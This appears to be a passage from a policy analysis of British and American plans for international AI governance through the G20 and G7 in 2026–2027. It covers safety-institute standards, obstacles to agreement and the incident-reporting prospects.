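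Burnham presented the matter as urgent. The day before, the British institute had written to the prime minister that companies are using AI to build their next models. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The plan would give a safety institute a direct part in the G20's work for the first time. The British institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the leaders meet in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. This is close to the division of labour described above, but with one institute in place of the Network, which Burnham's announcement does not mention. Other governments might accept standards from the Network's ten members more easily than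 standards from the country in the chair, and involving the Network would also include Kenya and Singapore in the work.

#### What stands in the way

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on more than the whole G20 could, but it might look much like the Paris Call, which Britain has already signed.

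The United States can keep anything it dislikes out of the compact, and a chair's statement from Britain would commit nobody else. A short text on incident reporting probably has the best chance of being agreed, because the United States has a reason to want warnings about foreign models and the Carolina Principles already support voluntary sharing of knowledge.

International talks can also delay national laws. The British government is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would be more useful than national ones for a technology that crosses borders. But if the G20 talks produce little by the end of 2027, Britain will have put off its own law for a year for little benefit.

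#### The American year in the G7

The Trump administration does not appear to have published its plans for AI in the G7. It will take over several unfinished pieces of French work, including the comparison of risk assessment frameworks and the possible high-level group on frontier models. It could drop either without having to explain why.

The work on banks looks more likely to continue, because the United States supported the Financial Stability Board's work on AI in the G20 this year and the G7's planned exercises on AI risks need no new organisation. Help for small businesses should also continue, as it has through every recent change of presidency. The other members could use the American G20 presidency to ask again for reliable access to American models, which matters more to most of them than another set of principles.

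Each of the two governments will need the other's consent in the forum it chairs, so both have some room to bargain. Britain is also due to chair the G7 in 2028 if the rotation holds, so it could take proposals that the G20 rejects to that smaller group a year later.
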